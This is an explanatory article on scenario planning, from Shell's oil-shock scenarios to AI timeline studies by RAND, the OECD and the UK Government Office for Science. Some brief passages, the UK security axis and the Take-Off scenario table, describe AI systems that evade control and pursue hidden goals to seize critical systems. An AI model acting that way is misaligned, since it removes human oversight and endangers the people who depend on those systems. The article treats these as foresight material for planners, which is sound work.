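# Scenario Planning for Technology Futures and Its Use in AI Timelines

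## What scenario planning is and how it differs from forecasting

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how the world around their organisation could develop, then work out how a plan would fare in each. The method developed in American defence research and the oil industry during the Cold War. Governments, companies, environmental bodies and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use it. Forecasters, by contrast, try to determine which outcome is most likely, or how likely each outcome is.

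A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, written to explore or test something. It is not by itself a prediction. A scenario set is a group of scenarios written together so that they contrast with one another.

### What counts as a scenario

Specialists have complained since the 1960s that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. To test this complaint, Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature from 1967 onwards for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were real definitions, and sorted the most common terms in them into six properties. A scenario concerns the future, deals with outside forces that the organisation cannot control, and takes the form of a story or description. It is plausible, meaning possible and free of self-contradiction. It also belongs to a set and differs in some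 way that matters from the other members. Spaniol and Rowland turn these properties into yes-or-no questions, and anything that fails one of them is not a scenario in their sense.

The agreement they found is real but uneven. Words about the future and the outside world made up 45% of the vocabulary they counted, while words about sets and differences made up only 21%, and most of the texts came from a single school. They also excluded negative definitions, so their count cannot show how many writers define a scenario by saying it is not a forecast. Under a strict reading of the test, a story that isn't part of a set would not count as a scenario. Everyday usage is looser, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes one story for a set.

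### One question, three kinds of answer

In 1971, the directors of a hypothetical oil company are considering building a refinery. It will need about five years to start operating and fifteen to pay for itself, so they want to know what crude oil will cost in 1975 and after.

A point forecast gives the directors one number, say $2.50 a barrel. They can put it in a budget, but they don't know how far off it may be. A probability distribution might give a 70% chance of a price below $3, a 25% chance of $3 to $6, and a 5% chance of anything higher (these figures are invented). The directors can then weigh a likely profit against a small chance of ruin, and once the forecaster has made enough of these forecasts, somebody can score their accuracy.

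A scenario set instead gives the directors several accounts of the future. In one, the exporting governments decide that oil in the ground is a better investment than money in the bank, so they hold back production and the price jumps. In another, the importing countries ration fuel and subsidise coal, and refineries stand half idle. In a third, new fields open on several continents and business goes on as before. None of these accounts has a probability attached, so the directors can't learn from them which future deserves most of their money. But they can see why the price might move, what else would move with it, and what would happen to the refinery.

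Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, made the best-known case against relying on forecasts in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). He argued that forecasts are often right because the world often stays much the same, so they fail when a company most needs them, at a major shift. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was 2.1% growth for 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. In 1978, a respected oil company forecast a range for future world oil demand, and by 1984 demand was far outside it. Wack chose both examples, and in both the forecasters were too sure of themselves. The examples count against single numbers and narrow ranges, but not against a forecast that gave a deep recession a 10% chance.

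### Exploring, aiming and guessing

Exploratory scenarios start from the present and run forward. IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, defines them as examining a range of plausible futures that follow from the possible paths of driving forces such as technology, the economy or climate change. Normative scenarios, which IPBES also calls target-seeking, start from a desired outcome and work back to the steps that would lead there. The oil company could use an exploratory study to examine what might happen to demand. A normative study might begin with a government's goal of halving oil imports by 1985 and work out what would have to change, and by when. A reader who mistakes a normative scenario for an exploratory one will confuse the desired outcome with an expected one.

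Writers also use these terms differently. The French scholars Durance and Godet, quoted by Spaniol and Rowland, say normative scenarios can start from feared ends as well as desired ones. They describe exploratory scenarios as leading to "likely" futures, a word Shell's planners avoided. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford distinguishes three main schools, based on plausibility, preference and probability.

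The best-known recent example of a single detailed best guess is *AI 2027*, a story about the rapid development of superhuman AI that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Such a story has the form of a scenario but makes the same kind of claim as a forecast. It fails the last two of Spaniol and Rowland's questions because there is little or nothing to contrast it with.

### Kahn, Shell and the oil shock

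Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, made his name by thinking through hypothetical courses of nuclear war. He took the word "scenario" from the cinema. Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and by one account the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Kahn as the more dignified term. Kahn liked it because it emphasised story rather than forecasting. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

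Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France. In *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write that the Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French asked what should happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but instead made plausibility their first requirement for a scenario.

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven forecasting system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. That same year, manager Jimmy Davidson assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran, to think about the future. Wack joined them in 1971. Their first full set of four neatly quantified scenarios was a disappointment because top managers couldn't see how to use them.

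Wack's team studied the oil exporters one by one and found none with both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the proceeds. Saudi Arabia, for example, had plenty of oil but no good use for much more money, while Indonesia needed the money but had far less oil. No exporter therefore had a motive to pump as much as the industrial countries expected to buy. In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios. Three began with a supply crisis, and the other three showed what it would take to avoid one. Wack called one of those three the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed three extremely unlikely things to happen together. In 1973 the team went further and treated the disruption as a predetermined element, a development already under way that will appear in every scenario.

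The shock came in October 1973, when Arab exporters cut supplies during their war with Israel. Shell's planners had foreseen its direction and its underlying cause, a shift of power from consumers to producers, but not its date. Their 1972 scenarios put the shock in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The 1973 scenarios left open when it would come, how high prices would go and how the players would react.

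Shell's planners also failed to foresee the size of the price rise. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, draws on the original scenario books and on memories of joining Shell as chief economist in January 1974. In January 1971 the planners apparently could not imagine a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later the highest price in any of their scenarios was $6.15. Jefferson had privately guessed $10 to $12, and reports that this proved right. Wack does describe a tripling in the 1971 scenarios, but it was in the tax that producer governments took, and the planners expected it in 1975. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, therefore overstate the case when they credit one of the scenarios with anticipating the tripling of oil prices after the war.

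Even the team's most famous image, "the Rapids", is hard to date. Wack attaches the name to the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says it first appeared in a book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on the scenario archives, treats the claim of foresight as the start of a myth that consultants later enlarged. Wack and Jefferson were both insiders with an interest in how the story was told, but Jefferson deserves more trust on prices because his figures come from documents that bear dates.

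Foresight also did not always lead to action. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Some people acted on the wrong part of the work. A 1971 scenario with more coal and nuclear power contributed to Shell's decision to buy half of a reactor business in 1973. Shell left the business in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor at a profit.

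The method still spread. Wack's articles in the *Harvard Business Review* made Shell the model to copy, though Wack criticised bad copies. His second article of 1985, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, opens with a futurist's set of six scenarios, which Wack found beautifully written but impenetrable. Shell's own 1972 set had also contained six, which Wack conceded was far too many. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's team in the early 1980s, took the method to a consultancy, Global Business Network, where he popularised a simple recipe of crossing two uncertainties and writing up the four combinations. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, credit that recipe with making the method easy to teach. They also point to workshops in South Africa near the end of apartheid, where planners with Shell experience brought together political and business leaders. Wilkinson and Kupers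 cite a US government estimate that 85% of the scenario studies in one survey derived from Shell's process. Shell's own top managers, though, largely ignored their planners' scenarios during the 1980s.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The managers could do nothing with the 1971 scenarios, even though they regularly staked millions on exploratory wells without knowing whether they would strike oil. Wack's explanation was that for drilling they had geological knowledge, comparable sites and familiar ways to spread the danger. This is risk in the technical sense, where people know the possible outcomes and can get the odds from past cases or a sound theory. Under deep uncertainty, the odds are unknown, and people disagree even about the range of outcomes or which model of the world should generate it.

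Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988, argues in *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process* that a probability has meaning only for an event that belongs to a class with known statistics, like the weather, or whose odds follow from first principles, like a throw of dice. Strategic questions tend to be unique, so an expert who assigns a probability to one is reasoning by an analogy that nobody can test (the internet will reach everyone because the telephone did). He calls the resulting numbers "untestable, arbitrary, and meaningless". He would have planners use scenarios as an engineer uses a wind tunnel, to try out strategies under different conditions.

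We can judge forecasters on several hundred forecasts, even though nobody can check a single forecast of a unique event, so van der Heijden goes too far. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the forecasting platform Metaculus has done well on questions that have come due. They also caution that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events, which supports part of van der Heijden's point. Powerful AI was such an event when they wrote. Experts disagreed about whether the methods of the time could produce it at all, and so about which outcomes were possible as well as how likely they were.

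### What people mean when they date AGI

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for RAND, where Kahn once worked. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it. Much of the review concerns vocabulary, because people who argue about the future of AI often use the same words to mean different things.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to change as the technology advances. A timeline is a forecast, ideally a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater ability, and the term also refers to how fast this happens. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, because human-level AI could improve slowly or quickly whether it arrives soon or late.

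Most AI timelines are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues collect eight definitions, and the following six show how much they vary.

| Definition | What AI must do to meet it |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
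| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cognitive equivalence | Match a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, such as reasoning and memory |
| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all of the work of developing AI |
| Transformative AI | Change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

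A psychologist could judge cognitive equivalence with a battery of tests, but only the course of the economy could show whether AI is transformative. The same label can also have two definitions. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as in the table, but in their summary they define it as machines outperforming humans at every task.

A time horizon measures present AI systems. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI system on the same tasks. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a five-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a person five hours, though the system may finish in minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 was nearly five hours, and newer models have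 since passed it. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for real work, and the same system's horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter.

A forecast date depends on which event the forecaster has in mind, as well as on the definition. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Organisations then deploy it in widely used products and work routines. Later it begins to transform society, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing lagged by two to four decades. Software can spread faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

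Suppose a computer scientist expects AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will transform work. A fifteen-year gap would be short compared with the time electricity took to transform the economy.

Wording can create a wider gap than that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the time deployment takes. But respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so phrasing seems to account for much of the 69-year gap.

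Even when terms are clear, people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AI will meet a fixed standard. But the choice of terms matters in practice. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

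## Setting the question and choosing the uncertainties

Planners begin with a focal question, which is the decision or plan the scenarios are meant to inform. "What will AI be like in 2032?" is too vague, because nobody could tell which parts of the answer matter.

Suppose a hospital group must decide early in 2027 whether to hand its referrals, appointment bookings and patient letters to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The contract would run until the end of 2032. The focal question is whether to sign, and on what terms. The board owns the decision because it can sign, refuse or negotiate.

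The question should also be neither too narrow nor too broad. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science points out that a study of the future of the car is likely to miss changes that a study of transport or mobility would catch. If the hospital group looks only at booking software, it may not notice that patients could soon have their own AI agents, which would book and cancel thousands of appointments. If it looks at all of AI in medicine, it will spend its time on topics such as drug discovery.

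*A Scenario-based Approach to Strategic Planning* (Wulf, Meißner and Stubner, 2010) uses a checklist of five questions to set the scope of a scenario project before any other work starts. One client, a medium-sized German solar company, chose to examine its company-wide strategy up to 2015. Its top managers would take part, and competitors and research institutes would supply outside views.

The board must then separate what it can choose from what it can't control. It decides how much freedom to give the agents and how many clerks to keep, but not how good the agents become, what the supplier charges in 2030 or what the law requires. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI governance, observes that a condition one actor must treat as fixed may be one that another can change. The hospital must accept whatever international safety standards exist, for example, while a government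 can help negotiate them. Scenarios written for a ministry may therefore need changes before a hospital can use them.

### Interviews and driving forces

The next step is to identify what could affect how the future turns out. Shell's planners developed seven interview questions for this, which the Government Office for Science still recommends. Interviewers first ask what the interviewee would want to know from a time-traveller who had seen how things turned out. They also ask about the signs of a good outcome and a bad one, what the organisation would have to change, what it can learn from its past, and which decisions cannot wait. Finally, they ask what the interviewee would do without constraints.

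Each interview takes about an hour, and the interviewers quote people only anonymously. Most of the strategic issues come up in the first 12 to 15 interviews inside the organisation, and outsiders then add different views. The interviewers should look for people on opposite sides of a current debate. The hospital might talk to the supplier's engineers, the clerks' union, a privacy lawyer and a family doctor who refuses to deal with machines.

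Wulf and colleagues instead use a questionnaire and compare the answers of different groups, including outsiders, to find managers' blind spots. In the solar project they collected 29 factors, found no blind spots, and concluded that the managers had overlooked nothing important. That conclusion was too strong, because the outsiders were competitors and researchers who followed the same industry and could easily have overlooked the same things.

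Planners turn this material into a list of driving forces, the developments that could change the answer to the focal question. Many check the list against six headings: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. The check is especially useful for AI, where planners can list mostly technological forces and leave out voters, courts and electricity. Each entry should name a direction of change, such as "sustained economic growth in China" rather than "the economy", so that people can argue about it.

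### Ranking by importance and uncertainty

Planners then place each force on a grid by its importance to the focal question and the uncertainty of its outcome. Wulf and colleagues credit the grid to van der Heijden's work at Shell. Forces that are both important and highly uncertain are the critical uncertainties, and the scenarios will differ in how these turn out. Important forces with a fairly certain outcome are the predetermined elements, which planners do not vary between scenarios. For the hospital, an ageing population would be a predetermined element.

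Wulf and colleagues drop every factor of low importance, but the Government Office for Science monitors the uncertain ones because they may become important later. Monitoring them is safer for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

The ranking depends on judgement, even when it is expressed in numbers. For *Net zero society* (2024), the Government Office for Science brought together 35 people from government, business, universities and elsewhere to consider how British society might change by 2050. They scored each force from −4 to +4 for importance, defined as the size and duration of its effect on emissions or energy use, and again for uncertainty. They rated renewable electricity as important but low in uncertainty, because trends and policies already pointed in one direction.

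An average score can hide an important uncertainty when raters confidently disagree. Suppose ten people rate how uncertain the future price of AI agents is. Five are sure it will fall and five are sure it will rise, so all ten give it a low score of −4. The average makes the price look settled, although the group is evenly split. Planners can reveal the disagreement by asking each person which outcome they expect, as well as how sure they are.

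Planners can also put a force in the wrong part of the grid. In the solar project, Wulf and colleagues classed changes to the EEG, the German law behind the industry's subsidies, as a predictable trend. But they included cuts to German subsidies in only two of their four scenario descriptions and advised the company to lobby against such cuts, so the change was not predetermined.

### A year or a milestone

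The Government Office for Science advises planners to set scenarios at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. But its own *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, covers less than five years, with a short outlook to 2040.

AI can change a great deal in that time. The office cites METR's time horizon for leading models, which rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Those two figures imply a doubling about every three months, though the office also gives a doubling time of about seven months. If the seven-month rate continued to the end of 2030, the horizon would be nearly two working years. At the three-month rate it would be millions of hours, far beyond the range where the measure is useful. Neither extrapolation is a forecast, but the gap between them shows that a planner who has fixed the year has still settled little about what AI will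 be able to do by then.

A calendar year suits budgets because salaries and contracts fall due on dates. Safety measures are better tied to a capability milestone, the point at which AI can first do a specified task. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. They would have programmes for displaced workers respond to observed effects on jobs, and would fund research steadily whatever the timeline.

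The choice changes what the hospital's scenarios contain. If they are all set at the end of 2032, AI agents may still need a clerk to check every unusual referral in one scenario and run the whole service in another. The scenarios then differ mainly in what the agents can do, and the board can compare the costs.

The scenarios could instead be set at the moment when an agent can first run the referral service for a month unaided. Capability is then the same in every scenario, and the date becomes an uncertainty instead, perhaps 2028 in one and 2036 in another. The scenarios may also differ over whether criminals have equally capable agents, and whether the hospital still employs anyone who could take over if the system failed. The first set of scenarios helps the board price the contract, while the second shows which safeguards it needs before the agents take control and how long it may have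 to build them.

A milestone has drawbacks. AI may pass it inside a developer's laboratory without customers knowing, experts may disagree about whether AI has passed it, and it can't serve as a date in a budget. The hospital could reasonably use 2032 for budgeting and the milestone for safety planning.

### The UK government's six uncertainties

The Government Office for Science built its 2030 scenarios from six critical uncertainties, drawing on workshops and outside experts. It gave each uncertainty a scale from 1 to 5.

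| Uncertainty | What 1 means | What 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones and cannot drive breakthroughs by itself | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and produces breakthrough insights |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI, and the public has limited access | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
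| Security | AI often acts in unintended ways and evades control; severe malfunctions and misuse are widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; malfunctions and misuse are less frequent and severe |
| Adoption | People and businesses use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | AI is part of business and daily life everywhere, with wide access and autonomy |
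| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers, and many new roles appear | AI mainly replaces workers, and fewer new roles appear |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict and disrupts supply chains | Competition continues, but countries agree on shared standards and supply is fairly stable |

The ends of each scale mark what the team thought plausible for 2030, not absolute limits. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026. At that score, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, though people still occasionally have to step in. The lowest adoption score still means widespread use, and the highest security score still allows some malicious use. A high score isn't always good, as the row on labour displacement shows.

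None of these scales includes a future in which AI stops improving. If the hospital's contract pays off only when the agents get better, the board cannot use this set to test what happens if they don't. It would have to add that case, provided that someone it interviewed could defend it.

The team acknowledges other gaps. Social effects such as loneliness and job quality have no scale of their own, although the written scenarios touch on them. Public trust is counted under adoption, even though the team thinks it could be one of the most important influences on whether people use AI. Because every score describes conditions in 2030, the scores alone cannot show whether AI reached them gradually or in a sudden jump during the final year.

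### RAND's three disagreements

Sarma and colleagues trace the disputes about when AGI will arrive and what it will do to three questions, one of which is how fast such a jump would happen.

On capability, Sarma and colleagues ask whether developers can reach AGI by training existing kinds of model with more computing power and data, or whether they need new approaches. Supporters of the first view note that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Doubters think current designs lack something essential, such as an understanding of cause and effect, and warn that good human-written text is running out. Sarma and colleagues would check whether the improvements from training runs costing $10 billion or more carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

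The diffusion question is how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. People who expect rapid change think that very capable systems could help organisations overcome the obstacles to using them. Others expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of work to delay it. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when using early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The trial does little to settle the question, because those tools are now well out of date and both sides can explain the result.

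Experts hold three main views on how fast takeoff will be. Some argue that AI will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up greatly, which would give everyone years of warning. Others think that automated research inside a laboratory could compress years of progress into months or weeks before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep superintelligence a decade or more away even after AI can do all the research. The most direct evidence is the share of AI research that AI itself performs, but developers hold the best data on this. A rising share might also mean only that progress now takes more effort.

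This list leaves out several things the hospital needs to consider, including who controls the best systems, whether they act as intended, how criminals use them and whether countries cooperate. It also puts the use of AI and the loss of jobs together under diffusion. Sarma and colleagues were explaining why forecasts differ, and they point readers to separate work on ownership and governance. Their questions still help a planner using the British scales by suggesting causes for a score. For example, capability might score 1 because existing designs have reached their limits or because a war has cut off the supply of chips, and a hospital would prepare differently for each.

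No list of uncertainties suits every question. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law in which Hua and Belfield's uncertainties included the number of AI developers and whether they compete or cooperate. The AI company Anthropic used a single uncertainty to plan its safety research, how hard it will be to make AI safe.

### Faults in an axis

Planners turn each critical uncertainty into an axis, a scale between two contrasting outcomes. They then combine the outcomes into scenarios, so a bad axis spoils every scenario that depends on it.

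An axis sometimes combines two uncertainties. The Government Office for Science originally counted labour displacement as part of adoption, then separated them after comments from peer reviewers. Firms that use AI everywhere could either keep their staff or dismiss them, and a single scale cannot represent the difference. Planners can detect this fault by trying to place a plausible future on the scale. The security axis still fails this test because its lower end combines AI that escapes control with people who misuse AI, and a system that obeys every instruction can still be misused. The hospital would need limits on its own agents to address the first danger and defences against other people's agents to address the second.

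Another fault is to build the planner's own policy into the background. If one of the hospital's scenarios includes the line "staff trust the agents after a successful training programme", it assumes that part of the plan has worked. Any sentence about what the owner of the decision will do is a warning sign. The British team avoided this fault by leaving out all new action by the UK government, so that departments could test their policies against the scenarios. This makes the politics strange in places, with unemployment above recession levels and no response from ministers. The hospital has to put government policy back in as an uncertainty, because British regulation is outside its control and hard to predict.

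An axis is also useless if nobody disputes it. If no interviewee will defend the claim that AI will be less capable in 2032 than in 2026, then growth in capability belongs with the predetermined elements. The UK's health department similarly treated high capability as given when it adapted the scenarios, because it wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. But the three scenarios it kept range from AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks to AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them, so capability still varied, even though the department didn't call it an uncertainty. The department also couldn't see how its plans would fare if the systems stayed unreliable.

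Finally, two axes may be so closely tied that they amount to one. The Government Office for Science defines its axes as independent, but its team generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to wider adoption. The team admits that cost, law or habit could prevent this, but none of its five scenarios pairs high capability with low adoption, the future expected by people who answer RAND's diffusion question by predicting slow adoption.

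## Combining uncertainties into a set of scenarios

After choosing their critical uncertainties, planners must decide which outcomes belong together in each scenario. Counting only the two extremes of each, the six British uncertainties combine in 64 ways, which is too many scenarios to expect people to read. Planners can reduce the number by working with just two uncertainties, or by listing every combination and cutting the list down.

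### The two-by-two grid

To make a two-by-two grid, planners take the two factors that rank highest for both importance and uncertainty, draw them as crossing axes, and write a scenario for each quarter. In an example from the UN Development Programme, the axes are the pace of technological adoption and social cohesion. Fast adoption leads to an inclusive digital society if cohesion is high, and to a world of technology elites and marginalised communities if it is low. Slow adoption leads to a united but stagnant society if cohesion is high, and to a divided one with little innovation if it is low.

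The hospital group could build four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether AI agents can run the referral service alone, and whether the law allows it. In the first, agents run the service alone. In the second, they could, but the law forbids it. In the other two, the agents aren't good enough, whether or not the law allows it.

A group can draw up a grid in one workshop, and anyone who remembers the axes can reconstruct all four scenarios. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed and flexibility among the technique's hallmarks. The grid has become so popular that other methods are neglected. In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) catalogued 23 techniques and regretted that most practitioners did not know the grid was only one of many.

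The usual objection to a two-axis grid is that two forces cannot represent the future. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight office, reports that many users of the simpler methods grow frustrated when they face complexity, though it was recommending its own method. The choice of axes also greatly affects which issues the scenarios cover. Six uncertainties make 15 possible pairs, so the British team could have drawn 15 different grids from the same research. A grid of capability and adoption would have left out security, for example, while jobs would have been missing from a grid of security and cooperation.

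Grids also tend to produce a best case and a worst case. This happens whenever each axis has one end that everybody prefers, as in UNDP's example. A board may then hope for the best scenario, insure against the worst and ignore the two mixed ones, which often involve the harder choices.

Defenders reply that the axes are only a framework, and that planners can work every other uncertainty into the four stories. Because all four stories deal with the same issue on the same scale, readers can compare them. FoAM's *scenario methods* quotes the futurists Curry and Schultz, who consider this focus the grid's main strength.

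The reply is fair, but it leaves a lot to the writer. If the hospital has six uncertainties and puts two on the axes, each quarter still contains 16 combinations of the other four. The writer picks one of the 16, usually without listing the rest, and nobody checks whether another would have suited the decision better. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method: Grid or frames?* finds that even planners from the same school interpret the grid in significantly different ways, and that it is harder to use than it looks.

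Curry and Schultz also compared four scenario methods, including the grid, and found that they led to different stories and insights. Their comparison was exploratory and cannot show which method is best, but it suggests that some of a scenario set's content comes from the technique rather than the evidence. The grid is a sensible choice when two uncertainties dominate a decision, or when a group has only one day to work.

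### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps all the uncertainties. Planners list the possible outcomes of each one, form every combination of one outcome per uncertainty, and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. Five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 243 combinations before any are removed. As Bishop and colleagues point out, the two-by-two grid is a special case with two uncertainties and two outcomes each.

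Planners can check pairs of outcomes instead of reading all 243 combinations. When two outcomes cannot occur together, planners remove every combination that contains both. This saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. For example, ten uncertainties with three outcomes each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, which applies the method to defence planning, distinguishes two grounds for removing a pair. The outcomes may contradict each other logically, or they may be impossible together given what we know about the world.

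Suppose the hospital group picks three uncertainties about the end of 2032: whether agents can handle every referral safely without staff, whether the law allows it, and whether most other hospitals run referrals safely without staff. Each has two outcomes, so there are eight combinations.

| Agents can handle every referral | Law lets agents act without staff | Most other hospitals run referrals safely without staff | Result |
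|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Remove: conflicts with the law |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | Remove: agents are not able to do it |
| No | Yes | No | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Remove: both reasons |
| No | No | No | Keep |

Two combinations are logically impossible, because other hospitals cannot be running referrals safely without staff if agents cannot handle every referral. We also remove two combinations based on a judgement about how hospitals behave, which is that most will not openly break a law requiring staff. One combination breaks both rules, so together they remove three and leave five.

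In the second row, agents are good enough and the law permits them to work alone, yet most hospitals still keep their staff. This slow-adoption future is internally consistent, because unions, insurers, old software or caution could each produce it. Expecting useful technology to spread quickly is therefore not a reason to strike it out.

Pairwise checking can miss cases where three outcomes are impossible together even though any two of them are compatible. A hospital might have enough money for any two of three new systems but not for all three. Planners therefore still need to read the combinations that pass the check.

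### How the British team chose five

The Government Office for Science combined this method with workshops when it built its first AI scenarios in 2023. More than 70 experts took part. The team had five uncertainties at that time, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it considered implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

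For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth axis, gathered new evidence and rewrote every scenario. It kept many of the earlier themes and added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. Six axes with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations. The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | What else happens |
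|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows; AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Organisations limit what AI may do by itself, growth barely rises, and job losses stay in certain roles |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones; AI is cheap, misuse is widespread and layoffs are considerable |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues; AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Allies share safety standards, people stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear and the economy booms |
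| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Two American companies dominate, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and profits flow out of the UK |
| Take-Off | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race, developers neglect safety, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems |

The most useful feature of the set is its pairs of scenarios with the same capability score. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability, but they score 5 and 1 respectively for global cooperation. A department can therefore hold the technology fixed and see how much depends on politics, markets and law. The scenarios in a pair also have different histories.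 In Slow Burn, progress slows because of limits in computing power, data and the design of existing models, while in Open Frontier a conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

Take-Off is the only scenario with extremely capable AI, but in it the AI is also out of control and countries are racing, so a planner cannot tell which of its problems come from the capability itself. A future in which AI outperforms nearly every expert and still does what people want would pose different problems, such as mass unemployment and the power of whoever owns the systems. Anyone preparing for very capable AI would benefit from adding that scenario to the set.

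### Four speeds of progress

A scenario set can also vary only one factor. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper, varies the pace of AI progress. It draws on published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, uses evidence up to October 2025, and assigns no probabilities to its scenarios.

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, though companies have built better products around them. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant that can do well-defined jobs lasting hours or days but needs people to define the work and review important decisions. In Progress Continues, it can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month, with only general directions. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategy,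 although robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

Hobbs and colleagues describe each future with nine indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. The main scenarios assume the abilities keep improving at about their present relative rates. Since this may be wrong, each scenario has two variants with different mixes of abilities. In one variant of Progress Continues, AI is highly capable but forgetful, and in the other it works well only in digital settings.

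The hospital could use Progress Stalls to fill a gap in the British set, which has no future where AI stops improving. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of drag and the sound barrier. They also give reasons to doubt that AI will stall, including that researchers will likely find some better algorithms by 2030. The scenario's numbers need updating, because its AI systems succeed half the time on four-hour software tasks, a third of the task length METR estimated for the month the paper appeared.

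A set with a single uncertainty needs no consistency check between axes, and its scenarios are easy to compare. But the hospital would learn little from it about prices, criminals or the law. Such a set works best as a detailed capability axis that planners can combine with their own uncertainties.

### What the Centre for Future Generations removed

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to build the scenarios it published in July 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that it judged fairly independent of one another. Each is a yes-or-no statement with a threshold, so the nine have 512 possible combinations. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when agents can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times faster.

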